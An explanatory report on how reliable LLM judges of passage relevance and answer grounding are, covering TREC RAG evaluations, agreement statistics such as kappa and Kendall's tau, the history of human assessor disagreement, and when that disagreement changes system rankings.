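# How reliable are automated judges of grounding and relevance?

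## What do these judges decide, and how is their reliability measured?

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade text. Developers of search engines and chatbots use these judges for grading they once paid people to do, mainly because a model is faster and much cheaper. This report covers judges that grade relevance or grounding. Relevance is how well a passage meets the information need behind a question. Grounding, which some researchers call support or faithfulness, is whether an answer's source backs its content. Both apply to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system retrieves passages and then writes an answer from them, often with citations. Developers use relevance grades to assess the retrieval and grounding grades to assess how closely the answer keeps to the retrieved passages.

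### Relevance, grounding and truth

Suppose a user asks how long it takes to climb Kilimanjaro, and the system retrieves this (invented) passage from an old travel page:

> Kilimanjaro, in southern Kenya, rises to 5,895 metres. Most parties take between five and nine days to reach the summit and return.

The passage is relevant because it contains the answer. A passage about the mountain's shrinking glaciers would be on the same topic but wouldn't help this user. Because usefulness comes in degrees, assessors (the people who label items for an evaluation) usually grade relevance on a scale. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a current scale from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), the yearly evaluation campaign organised by the US standards institute NIST. Each question is several sentences long, and the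 organisers split it into simpler sub-questions. A passage gets 0 if it is irrelevant, 1 if it is related but too general, 2 if it covers one sub-question, 3 for two or three, and 4 for four or more. Even a perfect answer to a single sub-question therefore gets only 2, because the higher grades depend on how many sub-questions a passage covers.

Now suppose the system writes three sentences and cites the passage for each.

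- Most climbers need five to nine days.
- Kilimanjaro is the highest mountain in Africa.
- The mountain stands in Kenya.

The passage supports the sentence about the days. The sentence about Africa's highest mountain is true, but the passage doesn't support it, so it is ungrounded. The sentence about Kenya is false (Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania), but the passage fully supports it, so it is grounded. A grounding judge should therefore flag the sentence about Africa's highest mountain and pass the one about Kenya.

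For grounding judges, a hallucination is content that the source does not support. Published "hallucination rates" that use this definition measure how often a system departs from its sources, not how often it misleads its users. A system that faithfully repeats bad sources can have a rate of zero.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, used three grades of support. Full support means that the cited passage backs all the information in the sentence, partial support that it backs some of it, and no support that it backs none. They instructed the LLM judge to consider whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" in front of the sentence. "Kilimanjaro is the highest mountain in Africa" fails this test if the cited passage doesn't say so, even though it is true. Thakur and colleagues found that human assessors occasionally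 marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage contained no support for it, and they suspect that these assessors were relying on what they remembered about the topic.

### From labels to a ranking of systems

One passage's grade is little evidence of how good a search engine is, so researchers compare engines using a test collection, which is a fixed set of documents, a set of questions, and labels that record which documents are relevant to which question. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, traces this design to Cyril Cleverdon's indexing experiments at Cranfield in the 1960s. TREC has used it every year since 1991.

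Modern collections are too large for anyone to read in full for every question. The one used in TREC's 2024 RAG evaluation holds more than 113 million passages, so TREC uses a method called pooling. Each participating group submits one or more runs, where a run is one system's complete output for all the questions. The organisers merge the top-ranked documents from the runs into a pool, and an assessor, traditionally the person who came up with the question, labels them. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant.

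Automated judges are appealing because human labeling is slow and expensive. According to Soboroff, a typical TREC task occupies about six contractors for two to four weeks. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a large campaign in the tens of thousands of dollars. In the 2025 RAG evaluation, the retrieval scores based on human labels cover 22 of the 105 questions.

A formula, most often nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), converts the labels into scores. It gives each passage in a system's ranked list credit based on its grade, with less credit for passages further down the list. Dividing the total by the total for the best possible ordering gives a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal. nDCG@30 counts only the first thirty passages. A run's score is its average over all questions, and sorting the runs by score gives the ranking of systems. In TREC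 2025, the best of 46 retrieval runs had an nDCG@30 of 0.69 under human labels, and the weakest had 0.26.

Grounding scores are simpler. Thakur and colleagues gave full support a value of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted precision is the average of these values over the citations in an answer, and weighted recall is the average over all its sentences, with 0 for any sentence that has no citation. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one sentence without a citation has a precision of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and a recall of 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. To save labour, the TREC assessors checked only the first citation of each sentence.

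### Measuring agreement on single labels

The obvious way to test a judge is to count how often its label matches an assessor's. The trouble is that raw agreement can be high for uninteresting reasons. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, worked through a series of small tables that show how. Here is one of them, recast as the labels that an assessor and an LLM judge might give to the same 100 answer sentences:

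| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: supported | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Assessor: unsupported | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two agree on 85 sentences out of 100. But the assessor passes 90% of sentences and the judge 85%, so they would agree often even if neither had read anything. By chance alone both would pass a sentence 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time, which makes 78% in all. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

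kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. In another of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, the two raters again agree on 85 items out of 100, but each uses the two labels about equally often, so kappa is 0.70.

A kappa of 0.32 is a fair score for the judge in the table, despite its 85% agreement with the assessor. A judge that passed every sentence unread would agree with this assessor 90% of the time, but its kappa would be exactly 0. Something similar happened in TREC 2025, where groups could submit automatic relevance labels for comparison with the assessors' own. A submission from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B matched the human grade 34% of the time, and another group's submission matched it 32% of the time.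 Despite these similar rates, Upadhyay and colleagues report kappas of 0.21 for the first and 0.00 for the second.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is, as the same tables show, so a kappa from data with few faults is not comparable with a kappa from data with many. Shankar and Bangdiwala therefore recommend a different statistic, though most studies of LLM judges still use kappa. On a graded scale, unweighted kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as the same disagreement as a 0 against a 4, while weighted kappa penalizes near misses less. Some studies also describe kappa values with labels such as "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40 and "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60. These labels come from a 1977 proposal by Landis and Koch, who based the cut-offs only on their own opinion.

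Two other numbers from the table are often more useful for catching faults. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the judge flags, here 5 of 10, or 50%. Specificity is the share of sound items that it passes, here 80 of 90, or 89%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, here about 69%. The judge that passes everything gets 50%, the same as a coin toss.

### Measuring agreement on rankings

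Often nobody cares about the individual labels, because the purpose of the exercise is to find out which system is better. The usual measure is then Kendall's tau. Suppose human labels put five systems in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a judge's labels put them in the order B, A, C, E, D. Five systems make ten pairs. The judge has reversed two of these, A with B and D with E, and has the other eight in the human order. Tau is 1 minus twice the share of reversed pairs:

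tau = 1 − 2 × (2 / 10) = 0.6

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Readers can convert a paper's tau into the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently, which is (1 − tau) / 2. A tau of 0.9 means that they order one pair in twenty differently, and a tau of 0.6 means one in five.

Including very weak systems can raise tau even if the judge is no better at telling the good ones apart. If five such systems are added to the example, and humans and the judge both rank them at the bottom in the same order, there are 45 pairs with the same two reversals, and tau rises from 0.6 to 0.91. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, found this effect in real data. They re-examined TREC 2024 results from UMBRELA, a relevance judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.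 Over all 75 runs, the tau between its ranking and the human one was 0.89. Without the 15 weakest runs, it was 0.84, which means about 8% of pairs were swapped. Among the 20 runs that were best by human labels, it was 0.51, with 24% of pairs swapped. This last figure is the most relevant to a researcher with a new method, who usually wants to know whether it beats the best existing ones.

Top-weighted tau (tau-AP in the literature) penalizes mistakes more heavily near the top of the ranking. In the five-system example, plain tau is 0.8 whether a judge swaps only A and B or only D and E, but top-weighted tau is 0.5 for the first swap and 0.875 for the second. The two measures can differ widely in practice. Farzi and colleagues ran the UMBRELA prompt on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, to score systems from a TREC 2025 task on report writing, and obtained a plain tau of 0.539 and a top-weighted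 tau of 0.278.

### Three levels of reliability

A judge can be reliable in its individual verdicts, its ranking of systems, or the absolute rates it reports. A company that blocks unsupported sentences before customers read them depends on individual verdicts. A team choosing between two retrieval methods needs the ranking to be correct. Anyone who publishes a hallucination rate, or sets a maximum for a product, needs the rate to be accurate.

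Some arithmetic shows how loosely the levels hang together. Let system A have 80 supported sentences out of 100 and system B 76. One judge labels all of A's sentences correctly and wrongly passes 8 of B's unsupported ones. It has made 8 mistakes in 200 verdicts, so it is 96% accurate, and it reports 84% for B against 80% for A. The ranking is upside down. Another judge is wrong about 30% of everything, whichever system wrote it. On average it will report 62% for A and about 60% for B. Its verdicts are poor and its rates are far off, but A still comes first. (The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 1.6, so it would take many more sentences to see it through the noise.)

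A judge's ranking of systems depends more on how its errors are spread across those systems than on how many errors it makes. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested this on general answer quality, a different task from relevance or grounding. They had 48 judges, built from models of that year, score the responses of 63 systems to 500 instructions, and compared the resulting rankings with one from human votes. The best judge reached a tau of 0.83. Judges that did better on a standard test of single verdicts were not always better at ranking systems, although Gera and colleagues caution that differences in prompts, and some tuning of models to that test, may explain part of the mismatch.

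An absolute rate can likewise be right while the individual verdicts behind it are useless. In another of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, two raters each mark 5 of 100 items as faulty, but no item is marked by both. If one rater is a grounding judge and the other is the assessor, both report a fault rate of 5% and they agree on 90 items, but the judge finds none of the faults and kappa is −0.05.

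For grounding, the TREC 2024 study lets us compare all three levels on the same data. Assessors and GPT-4o each graded 6,742 pairs of an answer sentence and its cited passage, from 45 runs.

- Single verdicts: the two gave the same one of three grades in 56% of cases.
- Ranking: the tau between the human and GPT-4o orderings of the runs was above 0.79, so roughly one pair of systems in ten changed places.
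- Absolute rate: assessors found no support in 2,338 pairs (35%) and GPT-4o in 1,211 (18%).

GPT-4o's judgments would have given a usable ranking of the systems, but a rate of unsupported citations about half the human one. The human rate may also be wrong. When another person rechecked a sample of the disagreements, they agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor. These figures therefore measure how much GPT-4o disagreed with NIST's assessors, and some of that disagreement comes from the assessors' own errors.

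In TREC 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues used a different model, GPT-OSS 120B, as the grounding judge. Its ranking of runs again correlated strongly with the human ranking, but its scores were mostly higher. The run that human assessors graded highest for support had a weighted precision of 0.84 from them and 0.95 from the model. The difference varied between runs, so a constant correction would not be enough. The run gpt41, from a University of Tokyo group, scored 0.57 with the assessors and 0.63 with the model, while hltcoe-gpt5.searcher scored 0.41 and 0.68, which put it ahead of gpt41 in the model's ranking.

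Relevance judges have shown the same leniency. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found that UMBRELA put more passages into each of grades 1, 2 and 3 than NIST's assessors did on the TREC 2024 questions. The same UMBRELA labels gave a tau of 0.89 over all runs.

A judge that often disagrees with people on individual comparisons can also rank systems differently than people do, though many researchers have more or less assumed that rankings hold up. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, preregistered that assumption as a hypothesis and tested it on current models. Five judges reread 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users see two anonymous chatbot replies and vote for the better one. Every judge's agreement with the votes was low, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. Their rankings of the nine chatbots ranged from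 close to the human ranking to nearly unrelated to it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each had a tau of 0.889 with the human ranking, which is 2 swapped pairs out of 36. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each had 0.667, or 6 pairs, and GPT-6 Luna had 0.167, or 15 pairs. The median of 0.667 was below the threshold of 0.8 that Han and Kim had set. The judges were choosing between whole replies, so these numbers do not carry over directly to relevance or grounding.

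Two features of the design make the kappas lower than they might otherwise be. The human reference for each comparison was a single user's vote. Han and Kim also removed all human ties from the sample but let the judges call ties, so every tie (12 to 22% of comparisons, depending on the judge) counted as a disagreement. The rankings average over many votes, so both problems affect them less. With only nine systems, though, swapping a single pair changes tau by 0.056, so small differences in tau between judges mean little.

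Absolute scores are also the hardest to compare across judges. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on workplace tasks, compares several judges on the same outputs. The capable judges all placed strong systems near the top and weak ones near the bottom, and their rankings differed mostly in the middle. But stronger judge models generally gave lower scores than less capable ones, so the benchmark's documentation warns against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard. Similarly, a gap between hallucination rates measured by two different judges may come from the judges rather than the systems.

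## How far do human assessors disagree about relevance, and why?

The comparisons so far treat the assessor's label as the reference, but a second assessor would often have chosen a different label. Researchers discovered this in the first evaluation of retrieval systems, which Gull described in 1956. The US Armed Services Technical Information Agency and the company Documentation Inc. each indexed the same 15,000 documents by its own method and searched them for 98 requests. Each team separately decided which documents were relevant, and the two lists had little in common. The teams then reviewed each other's lists and accepted some more documents as relevant, but they still agreed on only 30.9%, and the evaluation collapsed. Saracevic (2007) recounts this in a review of several decades of relevance research and adds that later evaluators learned never to use more than one judge per query.

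### What people mean by relevance

Saracevic (2006), in *Relevance*, opens with two dictionary definitions. Something is relevant if it has "significant and demonstrable bearing on the matter at hand", and a retrieval system achieves relevance if it finds material that satisfies the user's needs. A document can meet one definition and fail the other. Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*, a history that covers about 160 papers, splits an information need into a topic, a task and a context. For example, the topic might be the concept of relevance in information science, and the task writing a survey of it. The context is whatever else matters, such as the time available and the papers the person has already read, so a paper they know well is on topic but no use to them.

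Researchers have disagreed about what a relevance evaluation should measure. Fairthorne held in 1963 that only the words of the document and the request should count, because any text is relevant to any request from some user's point of view. Cooper argued in the early 1970s for utility, which also depends on qualities such as a document's accuracy, credibility and recency. Utility is closer to what users care about, but harder for anyone except the user to judge. Ellis called this the paradox of relevance in 1984, because the closer evaluators get to "real" relevance, the less they can measure it. Saracevic (1975), in *Relevance*, treated relevance as a measure of how effective the contact between a source and a destination is. On that view, the same document can be relevant to one reader and irrelevant to another.

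In the 1990s, researchers began asking users for their reasons. Schamber interviewed 30 users of weather information in 1991 and sorted their criteria into 22 categories. Barry interviewed 18 academic users who had requested literature searches, and in 1994 reported 23 categories. When the two compared their results, they found ten criteria in common and a high degree of overlap, even though the users and sources were so different. Saracevic drew on 16 studies, including these, to put the criteria into seven groups:

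- Content: topic, quality, depth, scope, currency, treatment and clarity.
- The document as an object: its type, format, availability and cost.
- Validity: accuracy, the authority and trustworthiness of the source, and whether the reader can verify the information.
- Fit with the situation: usefulness for the task, and urgency.
- Fit with the reader's knowledge: whether the document is understandable and new, and how much effort it takes.
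- Emotional response: fun, frustration or uncertainty.
- Belief: how much credence the reader gives the information.

People apply several of these criteria at once, and content usually matters most. Different people use much the same criteria but weight them differently. Children, for example, give little or no importance to a source's authority, while university teachers give it a lot. Most of this evidence comes from small groups of students and academics, and most of the studies only describe or count the criteria that people used. In 2006, Xu and Chen tested how strongly five criteria were associated with relevance, using 264 web documents that 132 students had chosen and rated. Topicality and novelty had the strongest associations, reliability and understandability had weaker ones, and scope had no significant effect.

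Test collections leave most of this out. Saracevic says their traditional design assumes that relevance depends only on topic, is either present or absent, doesn't depend on what else the reader has seen, stays the same over time, and looks the same to every judge (or varies too little to matter). He concludes that none of these assumptions holds, but notes that evaluations built on them helped produce much better search engines. Graded scales relax the assumption that relevance is either present or absent, but the TREC 2025 scale still measures how many sub-questions a passage covers, not whether a reader would trust the passage or already knows what it says.

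### What shifts a judgment

Two projects in the 1960s tested how much relevance judgments depend on things other than the document and the request. Cuadra and Katter (1967), in *Opening the Black Box of 'Relevance'*, asked 140 judges to rate nine abstracts for relevance to several short statements of an information need. The judges then rated the same abstracts against the same statements again, each imagining one of fourteen uses for the documents. The imagined use markedly affected the ratings.

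An assessor with only a short request has to suppose some use for the documents, perhaps without noticing, so two assessors can read the same request and judge against different needs. Any assessor who labels documents for a stranger's question has to adopt the stranger's intended use, and Cuadra and Katter hoped that further work would show when people can do this accurately.

*A field experimental approach to the study of relevance assessments* (Rees and Schultz, 1967) studied relevance judgments over three stages of a research project on diabetes. According to Mizzaro, Rees and Schultz found about 40 variables that affect judgments, and Cuadra and Katter found 38. The variables include the style and difficulty of the document, the wording of the request, the judge's knowledge of the subject and the rating scale. Rees and Schultz also found that judges gave lower ratings when they had more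 information, and that more scientifically oriented judges were stricter.

Later studies are mostly consistent with this. Lesk and Salton reported in 1968 that judges became stricter as their subject knowledge increased. Saracevic's review suggests that experts also agree more with each other, though only a handful of studies looked at this. People's needs also change during a project. Vakkari and Hakala followed 11 students for a term as they prepared research proposals. The share of references the students judged relevant fell from 23% at the start to 11% in the middle, then rose slightly to 13% at the end. Their criteria changed only slightly, so they seem to have become choosier as their projects became more focused.

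The evidence on document form is less consistent. In 1961, Rath, Resnick and Savage found no significant differences between judgments from titles, abstracts, other short forms and whole documents, but Saracevic did find significant differences in 1969. Hagerty compared abstracts of 30, 60 and 300 words and found that judgments from longer abstracts were closer to those from the full text. None of the studies in Mizzaro's history found that a longer summary made judgments worse.

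The order of documents should also matter, at least in theory. Goffman argued mathematically in 1964 that relevance can't be a proper measure unless it takes the relations between documents into account. For example, if two documents contain the same facts, the second one the user reads adds little. TREC's labels later provided evidence that order also affects assessors in ways unrelated to usefulness.

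### How often assessors contradict themselves

Because some websites have mirror copies and news agencies sometimes send out the same story twice, TREC assessors have often labelled virtually the same text twice for the same question. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) searched the labels from eight years of TREC for such duplicates and checked whether the assessor had given both copies the same label. They counted only pairs with at least one copy marked relevant.

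Assessors contradicted themselves on 15% to 19% of these pairs, depending on the collection. Two web collections used three grades (not relevant, partially relevant and highly relevant). Their rates were 19% and 24% if any change of grade counts as a contradiction. Most contradictions were between not relevant and partially relevant, and only about 7% were between not relevant and highly relevant. The rate varied greatly by question, reaching 79% on the worst one.

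Forgetting seems to be part of the explanation. In the larger web collection, the copies were on average 213 documents apart in the judging order when their labels differed, and 131 apart when they matched. Copies with different labels were farther apart in all five groups of collections, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Assessors were also more consistent when they had seen similar documents in between, which may have reminded them of their earlier decision.

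Assessors also tended to repeat the label they had just given. In the same web collection, they marked 20% of all documents relevant, but 42% of those that came straight after a relevant one. This could be because relevant documents were close together in the judging order, so Scholer and colleagues also looked at duplicates with conflicting labels. The second copy's label tended to match that of the document just before it.

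Longer descriptions of the question barely helped assessors stay consistent. TREC's first 100 questions had descriptions of about 60 words, compared with 20 to 30 in later years, and assessors contradicted themselves on 13% of pairs. Scholer and colleagues considered the improvement too small to attribute to length. How the assessors worked made more difference. For the sixth TREC, a separate group found and labelled relevant documents by running their own searches, instead of going through a pool in a fixed order. They contradicted themselves on 8% of pairs, against 16% for the official assessors. Searching tends to bring up similar documents together, so they probably had less time to forget their earlier judgments.

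### How often they disagree with each other

Studies that compare different assessors often report overlap, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. If two assessors each mark 10 documents relevant and 5 documents are on both lists, the overlap is 5/15, or about 33%. Documents that both reject don't count, so overlap is usually much lower than raw agreement.

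Most of the agreement figures that Saracevic collects are between 24% and 48%, though the studies did not all calculate them in the same way. Specialists also disagree. The four sets of labels for a collection on cystic fibrosis came from the researcher who wrote the queries, nine other researchers, four postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer, and their overall agreement was 40%.

The duplicates let us compare this with how well assessors agree with themselves. Scholer and colleagues left out pairs in which the assessor rejected both copies, so their consistency rate is also an overlap. For the sixth TREC, the official assessors' overlap with themselves was 84%. In a study by Voorhees, their overlap with a second group of assessors, from the University of Waterloo, was 33%. The two figures come from different sets of documents, and 84% probably overstates the assessors' consistency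 because they may recognise a duplicate. Even so, the gap is large enough that carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between people.

Demeester, Aly and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement*, describe the same pattern in FedWeb12, a set of labelled web search results. Assessors disagreed with each other much more than they disagreed with their own labels. Disagreement between assessors was especially strong at the top relevance grades. In contrast, Vakkari and Sormunen found more agreement on highly relevant documents. They had 26 students search for documents on four TREC topics, and the students identified 45% of the documents that TREC's assessors had called relevant, but 83% of those that additional assessors had called highly relevant.

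Some disagreement is about how relevant a document must be to count. In 2002 Sormunen had nine master's students relabel 5,271 TREC documents on a four-point scale. They rejected 25% of the documents TREC's assessors had marked relevant and called another 36% only marginally relevant. They accepted just 1% of the documents TREC had rejected. This looks more like a stricter standard than random mistakes.

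In *Assessors Agreement*, Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues (2016) compared assessors who differed in expertise and pay. They used health searches from CLEF, a European evaluation campaign similar to TREC. People created the queries by looking at images or videos of a medical condition and typing what they would search for. One query for ringworm was "dry red and scaly feet in children". The assessors were supposed to judge whether a page supported the correct diagnosis in the case description, which goes beyond matching the query. Five medical students, paid 20 euros an hour, provided the official labels. Two other groups then relabelled pages for 44 of the queries: unpaid medical students, as a class exercise, and lay volunteers from the researchers' labs.

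The unpaid students graded more leniently than all five paid assessors. On a scale from 0 to 2, the students averaged between 0.49 and 0.58 on the queries they shared with each paid assessor, while the paid assessors averaged between 0.02 and 0.38. Palotti and colleagues found that the students tended to judge pages against the query instead of the case. For example, a page about eczema might match a query about scaly feet but mislead the parent of a child with ringworm. The lay volunteers showed a similar trend.

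This doesn't show that paying people makes them better assessors, because the unpaid students also had no training and a strict time limit. Palotti and colleagues suspect that the lack of training was the main problem. The lay volunteers had training with the software and no time limit, but they had no medical background.

The paid students disagreed with each other too. Two of them judged the same three queries, and one gave an average grade of 0.01 while the other gave 0.27. Palotti and colleagues suggest that the difference came from pages about differential diagnosis, which is how doctors tell a condition apart from others that resemble it. One assessor counted these pages as somewhat relevant and the other didn't.

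### Slips, unclear instructions and different standards

These disagreements have at least three sources, which call for different responses. The first is slips, which are labels the assessor would take back after a second look. In the earlier example, where a user asks how long it takes to climb Kilimanjaro, an assessor might skim the passage, miss the sentence about five to nine days and mark it irrelevant. Many of the contradictory labels for duplicates are probably slips, but some may have arisen because the assessor's idea of relevance shifted during the work. Scholer and colleagues could not tell forgetting from a change of mind.

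Unclear instructions force assessors to guess what the question or the task means. For example, they may have to guess whether the user wants to know how many days the climb takes or how many days to take off work, including travel. O'Connor argued in 1967 that assessors will interpret an unclear request differently and so agree less. Palotti's unpaid students, who judged the query instead of the case, may be an example. Clearer instructions or better training would be the obvious remedy.

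Finally, people can read carefully, understand the task and still disagree, because they have different needs or standards. The Kilimanjaro passage answers the question, but it also puts the mountain in Kenya. One reader might take the answer and move on, while another might not trust a page that gets the country wrong. Both positions are defensible, since accuracy and trust are among the criteria that users themselves give for relevance. Discussion won't necessarily settle such a case. O'Connor found in 1969 that it can resolve disagreements, but the two teams in the 1950s were still far apart after theirs. (Each of them also had its own system to defend.)

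Only slips, where assessors fail to apply their own standard, are errors in the ordinary sense. When the instructions are unclear, a label can be called a mistake only after someone decides which reading to use. When assessors have different standards, they may disagree without anyone being mistaken.

When assessors disagree because they apply different standards, organisers can add a rule to the instructions. If CLEF had told its assessors to count pages on differential diagnosis as somewhat relevant, the two paid students would probably have agreed more. But patients would still differ in whether such pages help them, so higher agreement between assessors doesn't always mean that the labels are a better guide to what users want.

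Evaluations usually treat a single label per document, often called the gold label, as correct. Suppose 60 out of 100 users would find a passage relevant and 40 would not. If the assessor agrees with the 60, the gold label is "relevant", and a judge that agrees with the 40 gets the same penalty as one that misread the passage. With a different assessor, the same verdict might have counted as correct. Accuracy and kappa scores based on such labels therefore count both misreadings and legitimate differences as disagreement, and one label per document is not enough to separate them afterwards.

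Using a single assessor has advantages. If that person wrote the question, "relevant" can mean relevant to them, so their labels are correct by definition, apart from slips. One person is also likely to apply a more uniform standard across a question's documents than several people would. But as Demeester and colleagues point out, assessors often judge on behalf of users they have never met.

Demeester and colleagues instead treat a label as evidence of how likely a random user is to find the result relevant. They estimate this probability for each grade from a limited set of results that more than one assessor has labelled. Suppose second assessors accept 70% of the results a first assessor gave the top grade, and 20% of those the first assessor rejected. A search system would then get 0.7 credit for returning a top-graded result and 0.2 for a rejected one, since some users would probably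 have wanted it. This works only if assessors can, on average, put themselves in the users' position. The method also doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion, so Demeester and colleagues say evaluators should ideally filter out random labelling mistakes first.

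## When does disagreement change the ranking of systems?

In most experiments on this question, the ranking of search engines barely changed when researchers replaced one assessor's labels with another's, even though two assessors may share only about a third of the documents they call relevant. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, found seven such experiments and believed that was all of them.

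### The early tests

Lesk and Salton (1968), in *Relevance Assessments and Retrieval System Evaluation*, ran the first test of whether disagreement changes the ranking of systems. Eight students or librarians wrote 48 queries for a collection of 1,268 abstracts in library and information science, and labelled the abstracts for their own queries. Each then labelled the abstracts for six queries that someone else had written. Agreement between the two sets of labels was only 30%. Lesk and Salton scored three retrieval methods in four ways, using the query writers' labels, the second set of labels, only the documents both people had labelled relevant, and the documents either had labelled relevant. The order of the methods was stable across all four.

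This was weak evidence, because three methods can come in only six different orders. Cleverdon's 1970 test compared 19 ways of indexing the documents, so agreement by chance was less likely. He had three aerodynamics experts relabel the results for 42 of the Cranfield questions, and the new rankings correlated with the original one at 0.92 to 0.94. In 1979 Kazhdan compared one expert's labels with those of a group of 30, and the order of seven methods stayed the same with one exception.

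In 1992, Burgin used the cystic fibrosis collection, which has four sets of labels, to score six ways of representing documents on 100 queries. Average performance across the queries was about the same whichever labels he used, but there were many noticeable differences on individual queries. In 1996, Wallis and Thom compared two retrieval methods on only seven queries. The ranking of the two methods changed between sets of labels, although their scores were close throughout.

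Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, argued that the effects of disagreement on measured retrieval effectiveness were "almost completely unstudied", and that researchers could no longer assume they were small. He knew of the experiments by Lesk and Salton, Cleverdon, Kazhdan and Burgin, but according to Saracevic he mostly dismissed them because they left out factors that vary between real users.

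### Voorhees's experiments

Ellen Voorhees of NIST then tested the assumption on TREC's own collections. She presented the results at a conference (Voorhees, 1998) and published a journal version in 2000 under the same title, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*.

Her first experiment used 33 runs and 49 questions from the fourth TREC. The person who wrote each question had already labelled its pool of documents. For each question, two more TREC assessors then labelled a sample of that pool, with up to 200 documents the first assessor had marked relevant and up to 200 marked irrelevant. According to slides from NIST, 14 assessors took part. Voorhees dropped one question because one of the two additional assessors found nothing relevant to it.

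The overlap with the original assessor was 0.42 for one additional assessor and 0.49 for the other. Across all three it was 0.30. Students in a class discussion of the paper, *26-Sep Voorhees. Variations in relevance judgments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2013), picked out an extreme case, question 219, for which the original assessor accepted 133 documents. One additional assessor rejected 78 of these, and the other rejected all 133 but accepted a different document.

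Each question now had three sets of labels, any of which could have been the official one. Choosing one assessor per question gives 3^48 possible label sets for the whole collection, or about 8 × 10^22. Voorhees drew 100,000 of them at random and added three more: the original labels, the documents that any assessor accepted, and the documents that all of them accepted.

She scored every run against every label set by mean average precision. For each relevant document in a question's ranked list, precision is the share of documents up to and including that one that are relevant. Average precision is the mean of these shares over all the relevant documents, counting 0 for any that the system missed. If the only two relevant documents are in first and fourth place, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. The run's score is the mean over all questions.

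The rankings hardly moved. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), which reanalyses the same data, gives Voorhees's mean tau as 0.938, so on average about 3% of pairs changed order, or about 16 of the 528 pairs among 33 runs. A more recent paper lists 0.890 for her study, which would be between 5% and 6%. Voorhees also calculated a swap probability for each pair of runs. If run X beats run Y under 90,000 of the 100,000 label sets, their swap probability is 0.1. The maximum is 0.5. Swaps did happen, but their probability was generally small.

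Voorhees's second experiment used assessors who were less alike. For the sixth TREC, a team at the University of Waterloo had labelled more than 13,000 documents while preparing its own entry. The team used a middle grade for doubtful documents, which Voorhees counted as not relevant. Despite their low overlap, the Waterloo and NIST labels produced essentially the same ranking of 74 runs. She left out questions with fewer than five relevant documents because average precision is unstable for them. With only one relevant document, moving it from first to second place halves the score.

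The first experiment probably made the rankings look steadier than they were, because the additional assessors relabelled about 91% of the documents that the original assessor had accepted but only about 14% of those the original had rejected. The documents they did not relabel counted the same way in every label set, so the recombined sets contain few of the extra documents that a more generous assessor would have accepted. The 2012 reanalysis estimates that the overlap on the whole pool would have been 0.30 and 0.35, rather than 0.42 and 0.49.

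### Why the rankings survive

It helps to split a system's measured score into four parts:

measured score = true score + shared shift + system-specific shift + noise

The true score is what the system would get from the labels of the people it is meant to serve. The shared shift is the amount by which an assessor's habits raise or lower every system's score alike. The system-specific shift is what those habits add to or take from one system in particular. Noise is everything that varies independently from question to question. When we subtract system B's score from system A's, the shared shift cancels:

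measured gap = true gap + (A's specific shift − B's specific shift) + (A's noise − B's noise)

Suppose systems A and B have true scores of 0.50 and 0.46, and a strict assessor lowers both by 0.10, to 0.40 and 0.36. Both scores are now badly off, but A still leads by 0.04. Much of the disagreement in Voorhees's data seems to have been like this. In a passage the students quote, she notes that when one system scores relatively high with a particular set of labels, the others very likely do too.

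Averaging over more questions reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the measured gap between A and B on a single question is typically off by 0.20, five times the true gap. The typical error of the average gap over n questions is then 0.20 / √n, which is 0.04 for 25 questions and 0.01 for 400.

Suppose instead that the assessors like something about B, such as its longer passages, and this adds 0.06 to B's score alone. Apart from noise, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.52, so the order is wrong. The table, which assumes normally distributed errors, shows that adding questions makes the wrong order more likely.

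| Questions | Typical error of the gap | Chance that B comes out ahead: noise only | Chance that B comes out ahead: noise plus a shift of 0.06 towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.076 | 30% | 60% |
| 25 | 0.040 | 16% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 2% | 84% |
| 400 | 0.010 | under 0.01% | 98% |

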